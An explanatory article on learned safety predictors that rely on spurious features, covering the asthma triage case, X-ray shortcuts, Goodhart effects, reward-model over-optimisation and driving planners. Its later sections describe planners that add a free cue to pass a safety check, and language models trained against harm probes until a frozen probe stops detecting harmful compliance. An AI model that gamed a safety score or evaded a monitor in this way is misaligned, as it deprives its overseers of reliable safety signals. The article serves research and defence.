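# Detecting when a learned planner's safety predictions rest on the wrong features

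## A hospital risk model that rated asthma as protective, and the terms it teaches

A learned planner is a trained system that chooses actions or sequences of actions, such as a driving network, a robot controller or a language model that operates software on someone's behalf. Many of these systems contain, or run beside, a safety predictor, which is a second trained component that scores an input, an action or a whole plan as safe or unsafe. Developers usually judge a safety predictor by its accuracy on examples that they kept out of training. But it can be accurate on those examples by relying on some other feature that happened to accompany safety in the data. When that feature no longer accompanies safety, the scores go wrong, and developers can't foresee this from the earlier test results. A clear early case comes from a hospital project of the mid-1990s, where the plan being judged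 was to treat a patient at home.

### The asthma rule

The project, funded by an organisation called Cost-Effective HealthCare, aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Outpatient treatment saves money and is also safer for these lower-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for anyone with a weak immune system. The risk model was in effect a safety predictor for the plan "treat at home", and the doctor was the planner.

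*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) looks back on the project and reanalyses one of its datasets. The most accurate models of the 1990s were neural networks, which reached an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each feature a single weight. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, here a patient who died, above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the ranking is reversed.) The neural network was clearly the better choice by this measure, but the team decided not to use it on patients.

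The reason came from a less accurate but readable model, a rule learner trained on the same data. It produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team found the rule one night and asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek care early, and hospitals admit them at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

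So the rule described the records correctly, but it would have been dangerous as a guide to triage. Hospitals would have sent asthma patients home because of their low scores, even though their risk was low only because they had been kept in hospital.

The explanation for why the asthma patients survived is the doctors' interpretation of the pattern. Nobody tested it by comparing treated asthma patients with untreated ones, which would have been unethical. Nobody found the rule inside the neural network either. The team reasonably inferred that the network, as a more flexible learner, must have picked up whatever the rule learner had found in the same data.

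The team could have repaired the network for asthma by retraining it without asthma patients, dropping the asthma feature, or relabeling those patients as deaths. But they could not list the other similar patterns it might contain. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive care, and the network would have recommended sending them home too. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the mistake was a single visible weight, which a person could set to zero or change from negative to positive.

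The 2015 reanalysis gave that caution some support. Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve or two-way map that a doctor can inspect. The data covered 14,199 patients with 46 features each, and 10.86% of the patients had died. The model reached an AUROC of 0.857, slightly above logistic regression at 0.843, so making it readable did not reduce its accuracy. It again associated asthma with lower risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody on the original project had noticed because the rule learner had produced no such rules. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive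 care, but present this as something to investigate.

The model's curve for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory value, assigned lower risk to patients who had not had the test. This is presumably because doctors do not order it for people who look well, so a missing value reflected a doctor's judgment of the patient's health.

### Reliance, ablation and matched pairs

Several later tests measure reliance, which is how much a prediction changes when one feature changes and everything else stays fixed. In the additive model, if no pair term involves asthma, the reliance on asthma is f(1) − f(0), where f is the asthma term. This number is the same for every patient on the log-odds scale, where an increase of one point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. In a neural network, reliance varies from case to case, and measuring it requires changing inputs and observing the output.

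Ablation means removing or blanking an input, an internal feature or a direction in the model's activations, and measuring how the output changes. In the additive model, ablation sets one curve to zero. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not bias the predictions up or down.

Caruana warns that deleting the asthma column and retraining the model does not solve the problem. The 46 features include wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a retrained model could rebuild part of the pattern from them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in a hiring tool that Amazon developed. The tool was not given applicants' names, but it still inferred gender from the names of all-women colleges. Caruana advises keeping the troublesome variable in the data, examining what the model learned from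 it, and editing that.

A matched pair is two inputs that share surface features but differ in safety, or that share their safety status but differ in surface features. For example, two patients might have identical records except that one has asthma. Treating both at home would be more dangerous for the patient with asthma. A sound predictor gives that patient the higher risk, whereas the models of the 1990s would have given that patient the lower one.

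The hospital records could not have shown the outcome of this comparison, because hospitals did not treat such patients at home. This gap is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In the asthma case, following the model's advice would have caused the shift by withdrawing the care that had kept the death rate low. A planner that searches for highly rated plans can cause such shifts systematically. This is one way to produce the Goodhart effect, in which a measure stops tracking its target when it is used to make choices.

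### Shortcuts, and two senses of "spurious"

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. They first set aside the rules that don't fit the training data, then those that overfit, meaning they fit the training data but fail on new data from the same source. The remaining rules include the intended one and shortcuts, which fail when the data change systematically.

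Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a small network sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules give the same answers on new pictures with the same layout, so accuracy on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. When they moved the shapes around, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned position.

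The asthma rule fits this scheme, but testing the risk model at a second hospital might well have missed the fault, because doctors there would presumably also have rushed asthma patients into intensive care. The rule fails when asthma patients are treated differently, and no ordinary test set contained that change.

People call a cue "spurious" to mean either that it does not cause the outcome or that its link to the outcome will not hold where the model is used. Asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia, so it is spurious in the causal sense whatever the application. Whether it is spurious in the second sense depends on how the model is used. Although the asthma term is wrong for triage, Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths should keep it, because asthma patients will go on receiving fast care and the term will make the forecast more accurate.

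Chest X-rays provide a similar example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, discuss networks that look for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Many of the positive images in one large public collection show a chest tube, the treatment for the condition. Because the link between tubes and pneumothorax holds across hospitals, a network that detects tubes might pass its tests in each one and still miss emergency department patients who have not yet had a tube put in.

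A spurious cue is a feature that is correlated with safety in the data but does not cause it, so the correlation may not hold in use. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue, works on the usual test data, and fails on other data. These definitions don't identify the conditions under which a shortcut fails, so someone still has to show what they are.

### Clever Hans, and whether the information is used

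The method for showing this is over a century old. In the early 1900s, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Hans, across Germany. Hans answered questions about arithmetic, dates and spelling by tapping a hoof. A commission of 13 people, including a veterinarian, a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, correctly concluded in September 1904 that von Osten was not cheating.

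The psychologist Oskar Pfungst published a better test in 1907. He replaced von Osten with other questioners, and Hans still answered correctly, which ruled out fraud. He then used blinders to block the horse's view of the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right (89%) when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 (6%) when he couldn't. Pfungst also varied whether the questioner knew the answer, and Hans succeeded only when he could see someone who did. The blinders removed all visual cues from the questioner, and using a questioner who didn't know the answer removed only the cues that depended on knowing it, so together the tests amount to an early ablation study. Pfungst saw that the questioners unknowingly grew tense as the taps neared the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it.

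An ablation of this kind shows that the horse needed to see an informed person, but not which of the person's movements mattered. Some critics have argued that Pfungst should have performed the movements himself and drawn wrong answers from Hans on demand, which he never managed to do. Giving a false cue is a different test from removing one, and it can identify a particular cue when removal cannot.

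Both rest on the difference between information being present and a model using it, which is easy to overlook in a neural network. The questioners' posture gave away the answer to anyone who looked, but that alone doesn't show whether the horse used it.

The same gap exists with language models when a researcher trains a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, on a model's internal activations. If the probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones, the activations contain that information, but the model's decisions may not depend on it. To find out whether they do, the researcher has to intervene, for instance by ablating the direction the probe found or a feature isolated by a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set).

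Zech and colleagues tested whether X-rays reveal which hospital system they came from, and whether a pneumonia detector would use that information. They first trained a network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 99.95% of the images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Hospital system was also a strong clue to pneumonia, which appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. They then trained pneumonia detectors on sets of images that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. With equal rates, the detector scored an AUROC of 0.739 on new images from the two training sites and 0.732 on images from a third site, in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training sites and 0.641 on Indiana. Its score on the training sites had improved because it had learned to use the patient's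 location. The Indiana scores are rough because those images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the contrast is too large to be explained by that.

Two years later, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined detectors whose positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. They retrained such models and found AUROCs above 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from elsewhere. They also planted a false cue, which Pfungst had not managed to do. Radiographs carry small markers for left and right, and the style of these markers differed between the sources. In one COVID-positive image, replacing the marker with one from a negative image lowered the model's log odds from 10.0 to 4.4. Swapping random patches of the same size, a control for the damage that any pasting does,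 produced much smaller drops. A log odds of 4.4 is still about a 99% probability of COVID, so the marker strongly affected the score but did not determine the prediction for that image.

DeGrave and colleagues caution that testing in new hospitals, the usual remedy, can miss confounders that are present there too. If men and women differ in infection rates everywhere, a network that infers a patient's sex from the X-ray will keep part of its accuracy at any hospital. DeGrave makes a similar point about age in an account of the work by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school. According to DeGrave, a model that infers disease from a patient's apparent old age is "not wrong per se", but a doctor would not expect the finding to be based on age.

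A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found sharpness and contrast cues in one widely shared COVID collection but none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This result covers only those two cues. One of the three collections had supplied the positive images for a pooled dataset, and DeGrave and colleagues found that models trained on it still performed much worse on outside images.

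### Why training picks the cue

Geirhos and colleagues attribute a network's reliance on a metal marker instead of a diseased lung partly to how networks are trained. Cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification, penalises confident errors, and once a simple feature has made the predictions nearly right, little error is left to push the network towards a harder one. Standard optimisers also tend to find simple functions. The architecture also affects which features a network can use. The star-and-moon network was fully connected, and a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have used position in that way. More data of the same kind rarely helps, because it contains the same correlation.

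The X-ray detectors were an extreme case of this. All their positive training examples came from one source and all their negatives from another, which the researchers call worst-case confounding. Source and disease therefore predicted the training labels equally well, so the labels did not favour either.

A set of experiments from 2026 tested that situation with text. The experimenters used 37 two-valued features, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and harmful or harmless advice, and paired them with one another. For one pair, they trained a classifier only on Spanish code, with one label, and English prose, with the other. They then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features point to different labels, and it classified them by language. Across 663 pairs, with the correlation running in either direction, they measured how strongly each classifier followed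 one feature over the other.

Most of the outcomes fit a single scale. Each feature has a numerical strength, and the difference between two strengths predicts which feature a classifier will follow and by how much, as chess ratings predict a match. When the experimenters held out each pair and estimated strengths from the rest, they correctly predicted which feature the classifier would follow for 92.4% of pairs with full fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model, and 96.5% with linear probes.

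For a probe there is a short derivation. Let a be the average shift in the model's activations from English to Spanish, and b the shift from prose to code, with the midpoint at zero. Spanish code then sits at (a + b)/2 and English prose at −(a + b)/2. A strongly regularised linear probe points roughly along the difference between the two classes, a + b. Spanish prose sits at (a − b)/2, and its score is

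(a + b) · (a − b)/2 = (|a|² − |b|²)/2

The cross terms cancel. If |a| is larger than |b|, the score is positive and the probe classifies Spanish prose with Spanish code. The probe follows whichever feature moves the activations more, regardless of which one the labeler intended. This result is approximate because real features do not simply add. Fine-tuning tracked the size of the shift less closely, and seems able to learn from small cues that hardly move the average.

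The ranking of features is unwelcome for safety predictors. Language was among the strongest features, along with leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. Turning every sentence of a passage into a blatant falsehood barely changed the probes' outputs. After fine-tuning, harmful advice was stronger relative to competing features in a 27-billion-parameter model than in the 1.7-billion-parameter model used for the main runs, and the other safety features improved less.

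These results warrant some caution. A language model wrote most of the passages, AI agents ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The human author was about 80% confident in the overall story and thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong. The experiments also mainly used perfect correlations. These can occur, as in the COVID datasets, but most datasets only approach them.

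The experimenters tried several ways to make models use the weaker feature. A prompt instruction to classify by that feature and ignore the rest usually helped a fine-tuned classifier but did almost nothing for a probe. Counterexamples helped both, and their effect depended on their number rather than their share of the data. Adding a whole third combination to the training set, such as English code labelled as code, taught the classifier to handle the missing fourth in 69% of cases. The classifier failed systematically when the gap in strength between the features exceeded about 12.7 points of log odds, and most of those failures involved safety behaviours such as lying.

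## What happens when plans are chosen by a learned score

A classifier that relies on the wrong feature makes errors at a steady rate as long as its inputs come from the same source. In a planner, the inputs depend on the safety predictor's scores. The planner generates candidate plans and keeps those that the predictor rates highly, so it accumulates unsafe plans that the predictor mistakes for safe ones.

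### A rule that is 95% accurate until a planner uses it

Suppose a company has logged 1,000 plans, 900 of which were safe. A spurious cue, such as a statement that someone has reviewed the plan, appears in 855 of the safe plans and 5 of the unsafe ones.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 855 | 5 |
| Cue absent | 45 | 95 |

The rule "cue means safe" is right about 950 of the 1,000 plans, or 95%. It passes 860 plans, and 99.4% of those are safe, compared with 90% of all plans in the log. Anyone judging the rule by these figures would have good reason to install it.

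If a planner then searches for high-payoff plans, half of which are unsafe, and can add the cue to any plan without lowering the plan's payoff, every plan passes. The unsafe share of passing plans rises from 0.6% to 50%.

Part of this increase comes from the riskier candidates. If the planner had left the cue alone, the cue would still have appeared in 95% of safe plans and 5% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 475 safe and 25 unsafe plans would have passed, so 5% of the passing plans would have been unsafe. This kind of distribution shift affects any imperfect predictor. The rest of the increase, from 5% to 50%, happens only because the planner can add the cue without making the plan safer. If the predictor had relied on something that does make a plan safer, such as a longer gap to the car ahead, adding it would have improved the plan.

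A search that tries plans with and without the cue and keeps those that pass will end up with plans that contain the cue, even if the planner doesn't represent the predictor or aim to deceive it.

### A score that is partly right

Most learned scores track safety to some extent. Suppose a plan's score is S = T + C, where T is the plan's true safety, C is the contribution of the cue, and the two are independent standard normal variables. Since T and C have the same distribution, they have equal expected values given their sum. The expected value of T for a plan with score S is therefore S/2.

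If a planner draws n plans and picks the one with the highest score, that score averages about 2.2 for n = 10 and 4.6 for n = 1,000. The plan's true safety averages half as much, about 1.1 and 2.3. Drawing more plans does lead to a safer choice here, but the score overstates its safety by a growing amount. An operator who required a safety of 3 and relied on the score would accept the typical plan chosen from 1,000, even though its true safety is only about 2.3.

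The split depends on the two variances. With both averages at zero, a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* becomes

E[T | S] = S · Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(C))

If the cue's contribution varies four times as much as true safety, only a fifth of a high score reflects safety.

The result changes if C has heavier tails than T. A distribution is heavy-tailed when the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of true value and has sufficiently heavier tails, the expected true value of options scoring above a threshold approaches the overall average as the threshold rises, so in the limit the planner would do as well by picking a plan at random. This happens because a very high score nearly always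 comes from an extreme C and an ordinary T, whereas with normal variables both are usually fairly large.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the effect of optimizing a measure depends decisively on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful.

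A light-tailed error is reassuring only if it is independent of safety. Kwa and colleagues construct a normally distributed error that affects only options whose value is within one standard deviation of the average. These middling options then get almost all the highest scores, and the search misses the best options.

### Where the examples fit in the Goodhart taxonomy

Goodhart effects occur when optimisation breaks the link between a goal and its proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides them into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects.

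The score S = T + C with normal variables is their simplest model of the regressional type, in which selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, and suggests that this type is the easiest to address, by applying Bayes' rule. In the worked example, applying the rule means halving every score. This removes the overstatement but leaves the same plan ranked first, so it can't help the planner choose a better one.

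In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges, which may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were designed for. The heavy-tailed version of S = T + C is additive, like regressional Goodhart, but its effect is closer to extremal Goodhart because a relationship that holds for typical plans disappears among the highest scores.

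Exploiting the free cue produces a causal Goodhart effect, of the kind called metric manipulation. The optimiser changes the proxy directly without affecting the goal, as a teacher might change students' grades without improving their learning. If the planner is a separate agent pursuing payoff while its operators check for safety, the example is also adversarial, because an agent with different goals causes the score to stop tracking safety. The asthma rule would have failed causally too, because acting on it would have changed the patients' care. Halving the scores would not help in either case. Once every plan carries the cue, the score contains no information about safety to recover.

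A planner that searches within a learned world model, which predicts the results of actions, can exploit that model's errors in the same ways.

### Reward models and the over-optimisation curves

The best-measured case of search against a learned score comes from language models. A reward model scores answers to a prompt. Developers train it on pairs of answers for which people have marked the better one, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula

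P(A is preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B)

where s_A and s_B are the scores and σ turns their difference into a probability. They then train a language model to produce answers with high scores, or sample n answers and keep the highest-scoring one, which is known as best-of-n. The language model is the planner here. The reward model takes the place of the safety predictor, although it scores overall quality, of which harmlessness is only a part.

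Preferred answers tend to be longer, more neatly formatted and more agreeable. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) reviews evidence that reward models score answers higher for these attributes in themselves, and that language models trained on the scores exploit this.

Gao and colleagues measured the damage from optimising against a learned score in 2022, using GPT-3-era models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judgment. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, optimised answers against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

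They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which expresses how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, about 6 for n = 1,000. The gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α controls the early gain and β the later decline. In the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. This form was chosen after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment that went up to n = 60,000.

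Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. All these curves compare one learned model with another, and people might have disagreed with both.

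Regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall because, as Gao and colleagues point out, the formula for E[T | S] implies that the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. Heavy-tailed errors are one possible cause. Kwa and colleagues show that with such errors, a language model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, by giving an answer with an enormous score on rare occasions. A KL penalty would do little to discourage this.

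However, when they tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of token sequences, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for extreme sequences found only small gains. They think it is more likely that error and quality depend on each other, because answers with large errors have features that people dislike. They could not search all possible sequences, and OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

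### Matched answers as training data

The over-optimisation curves show that the proxies went wrong, but not which features were responsible. Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, uses matched pairs to train reward models to rely less on such spurious features, and it does not need a list of them.

They first ask a language model which attributes make an answer good, such as factuality or relevance. The language model then rewrites an existing answer so that one of these attributes gets better or worse and as little as possible else changes. These causal pairs keep an ordinary preference label. For neutral pairs, Srivastava and colleagues take two answers and attach them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now relevant, so the pair gets a tie label, and training pushes the difference between the two scores, Δ, towards zero through the loss

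−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

Any difference in length or style between the two answers remains, and the reward model learns to give no credit for it. New pairs that an ordinary reward model already handles confidently are discarded before training.

On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model ranks the better answer first, a model built on Gemma-2-9B scored 87.8% with Crome, compared with 81.2% with ordinary training and 82.5% with RRM, an earlier data-augmentation method. The safety score improved most, from 77.5% with ordinary training to 87.1%. On the chat parts of the test, several versions of Crome scored one to three points below RRM. On reWordBench, which modifies the same material by paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant text, among other changes, Crome did better than its rivals on 21 of 23 transformations. Its accuracy was about 20% lower than on the unchanged test, compared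 with a drop of about 22% for RRM, so most of the sensitivity to wording remained.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested the models under search by having each reward model pick the best of N answers and using GPT-4 to compare the picks. Against the ordinary reward model, Crome's pick won 28% of comparisons and lost 14% at N = 4, and won 45% and lost 22% at N = 32. Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties at both sizes, so its win rate grew because there were fewer ties. Srivastava and colleagues present this growth as a sign of robustness, but the results show a stable advantage over a modest range of search, well short of the tens of thousands of samples in the 2022 experiments.

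Srivastava and colleagues also acknowledge that the rewrites in these pairs only approximate a change in one attribute. For example, a rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also change its length. Attaching existing pairs to unrelated questions is partly meant to avoid this problem, since it requires no further rewriting. The paper's theoretical guarantee assumes perfect rewrites and two-valued attributes.

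In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure how well an answer reflects its prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct an internal representation of the prompt from sparse autoencoder features of the answer, and treat a small reconstruction error as a sign that the answer is on topic. Each training prompt has four answers from different sources, so that differences in style should average out. Adding this signal to the training of a 9-billion-parameter reward model raised its RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%.

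In a separate test, the decoder ranked the original answer above a stylistic rewrite in 87.7% of cases. A measure that ignored style would have favoured neither, so this suggests that the decoder penalises the added style or that the rewrites had lost some content. The decoder ranked answers that people had chosen above answers they had rejected about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the signal complements human preferences. The signal also poses a safety problem, because a refusal can look off-topic next to a harmful answer that does what the prompt asks. They switch the signal off when it disagrees too strongly with the human label.

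*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, which does not use constructed pairs. It splits the model's internal representation into two parts and computes the reward from only one. A second predictor is trained to predict the preference from the other part, while the representation is trained to make that predictor fail. Yang and colleagues report better results in mathematics and dialogue and less sensitivity to length and flattery. But the method still relies only on the labels to determine what belongs in the part that sets the reward. If length and quality always went together in the training data, the procedure would not reliably keep length out of that part. Constructed pairs can separate the two because they add examples that the original data lack.

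### Training a model against a probe

Developers can also use a probe as the score, training a language model until the probe no longer detects signs of harm in its activations. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", since a model may learn to evade the tool and keep the behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) tests whether a probe stays informative when a model is trained against it.

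The experimenters used two models that would comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B that they had modified to stop it refusing. At each of 50 training steps, the model wrote answers, a probe scored its activations, and the experimenters updated the model to lower the score, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour on harmless prompts. They froze the probe in some runs and, in others, refitted it after every step on the same labelled examples, using the model's current activations.

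The frozen probe failed as a training target. Its training loss went to zero, but the models' score for harmful compliance stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had moved in the same direction across the probe's fixed boundary, so the probe labelled everything harmless even though the two groups remained separable. A uniform shift doesn't change how a probe ranks examples, so its AUROC could stay high even after an alarm with a fixed threshold stopped going off.

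Harmful compliance fell substantially with refitted probes. The experimenters also trained a third model, Qwen3-14B, against probes for dishonesty. They tested it on prompts that pressure a model to contradict beliefs it has stated elsewhere. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes.

New linear probes, fitted from scratch after training, could still detect harm and dishonesty. After training against a single refitted probe, the AUROC of the new probes was 0.87 for Mistral, 0.90 for Llama and 0.98 for Qwen, compared with 0.88, 0.89 and 0.99 before training. The harmfulness figures were just as good after training against a frozen probe. So a probe used as a fixed training target stops working as a detector, but in these experiments the information stayed in the activations and could be recovered with a new probe.

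The main detection test used stored answers from a dataset, so it shows that the trained models still distinguish harmful text from harmless text. It does not show whether a new probe would catch a model that had learned to disguise its own harmful answers. The training run was also short, at fifty steps, and the experimenters tested the models' safety with attacks that were not designed to defeat this kind of training.

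The trained models got lower harm scores, but explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their responses to harmful prompts. Many responses were garbled, particularly Mistral's, and others reinterpreted the request. For example, the trained Llama model responded to a question about how to make a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. In another harmless recipe, a newly fitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* treats this as evidence that the harmful concept is still detectable. Because the recipe was harmless, these scores are also evidence that the new probe partly follows vocabulary.

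## Driving planners that react to objects which cannot matter

Every plan from a driving network implies a safety prediction, because a plan to keep the same speed assumes the road ahead is clear. Often no separate component makes that prediction. The network learns when to slow down by imitating recorded human drivers, and the recordings contain many things that coincide with braking but aren't reasons to brake.

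### The brake light

The best-known example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes two networks with the same design, trained on the same drives. The first sees the windscreen and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The second sees the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both accurately predict the human driver's actions on the recordings, but the first drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake when the indicator is on. The indicator comes on only after the brake is applied, so it is off when a pedestrian steps out, and the network does not brake.

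The rule scores well because a stop takes up many frames of video. If a driver brakes for three seconds and the camera records ten frames a second, the light is already on in 29 of the 30 frames. A network that follows the light gets those 29 right and misses only the first, where the driver decided to stop.

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) puts the mistake in symbols. On the recordings, P(brake | light on) is close to 1. But

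P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake)

which is small. The notation do(light on) means that someone switches the light on by hand, and a driver who sees that happen has no reason to brake. Imitation learning of the ordinary kind estimates the first probability, whereas a network that controls the car needs the second. Researchers call the resulting failure causal confusion. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also calls it the latching problem, because the network latches on to traces of its own earlier actions, and treats the hazard as the hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

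The car is only an illustration, and de Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. One group of networks received the expert's previous action as an extra input, shown in the games as a small number on the screen, and a comparison group did not. The networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the comparison group, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on held-out demonstrations better than the comparison group but scored worse when they played.

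De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from an earlier project in which networks drove in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network given the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one without them. But when the two networks drove, the one given past positions covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

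To fix this, they trained a single network that could act with any subset of its inputs hidden, tried different subsets, and kept the one that earned the most reward. This identified the true causes within tens of trial runs on the two control tasks. A car could hardly learn this way on public roads, because trying a bad subset could cause a crash. A second version asked an expert what to do in selected situations, but it did not help on the Atari games.

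### Good scores with blank cameras

Driving networks usually receive camera images along with the car's own speed, acceleration and heading, which engineers call the ego status. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested how much some well-known planners used the cameras.

Li and colleagues worked with nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Given a moment from a recording, a planner predicts the car's path for the next three seconds. The main score is displacement error, the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. A second score counts how often the planned path would hit another road user. Li and colleagues added a third, which counts how often the planned path crosses the edge of the road. They mainly studied VAD, a planner that detects objects and road markings and plans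 from them.

| Planner | Displacement error | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, normal inputs | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, all cameras blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, speed input set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |
| Small network without cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

With blank images, VAD's detection score fell from 45.5 to zero, so it located no vehicles, but its planned paths moved only 9 centimetres further from the human driver's on average. The small network in the fourth row, which received the ego status and a navigation command, had a slightly lower displacement error than the full planner. VAD did make some use of the camera images, since collisions rose by about two thirds without them, but the collision rate was so low to begin with that the increase is easy to miss.

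A car's speed determines where it will be in three seconds, so any planner given a false speed should predict wrong positions. The large error in the zero-speed row therefore shows that the planner relies on speed, but not that this reliance is a mistake. The evidence of a fault is in the row above, because a planner should not be able to drive almost as well without visual input.

### Why displacement error cannot reveal a shortcut

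The nuScenes test is open-loop, so the planner's choices never move the car. At each moment, the planner starts from the human driver's speed and position. If the human has begun to brake for a pedestrian, the falling speed already reflects that decision, and the planner can continue the braking without detecting the pedestrian. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves a simulated car, so the planner must start the braking itself.

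Averaging over frames also hides reactions to irrelevant objects. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually right. Suppose a planner matches the human perfectly in 99 frames out of 100 and stops 5 metres short in the other because of a roadside sign. Its average error is 0.05 metres, which would be the best result in the table above.

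Displacement error can even get worse when a planner attends to something useful. Li and colleagues built a simple planner and added a task that made it learn the road layout. Road-edge crossings fell from 4.26% to 2.60%, but displacement error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres. The collision score can also improve while driving gets worse. UniAD, another well-known planner, has a final step that adjusts the path to avoid other road users. This step lowered collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%, a Goodhart effect in which the collision score improved because the planned path left the road. The road-edge score can be misleading too, since VAD did best on it when a false speed of zero made it plan to stand still.

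### How CADET audits a planner one object at a time

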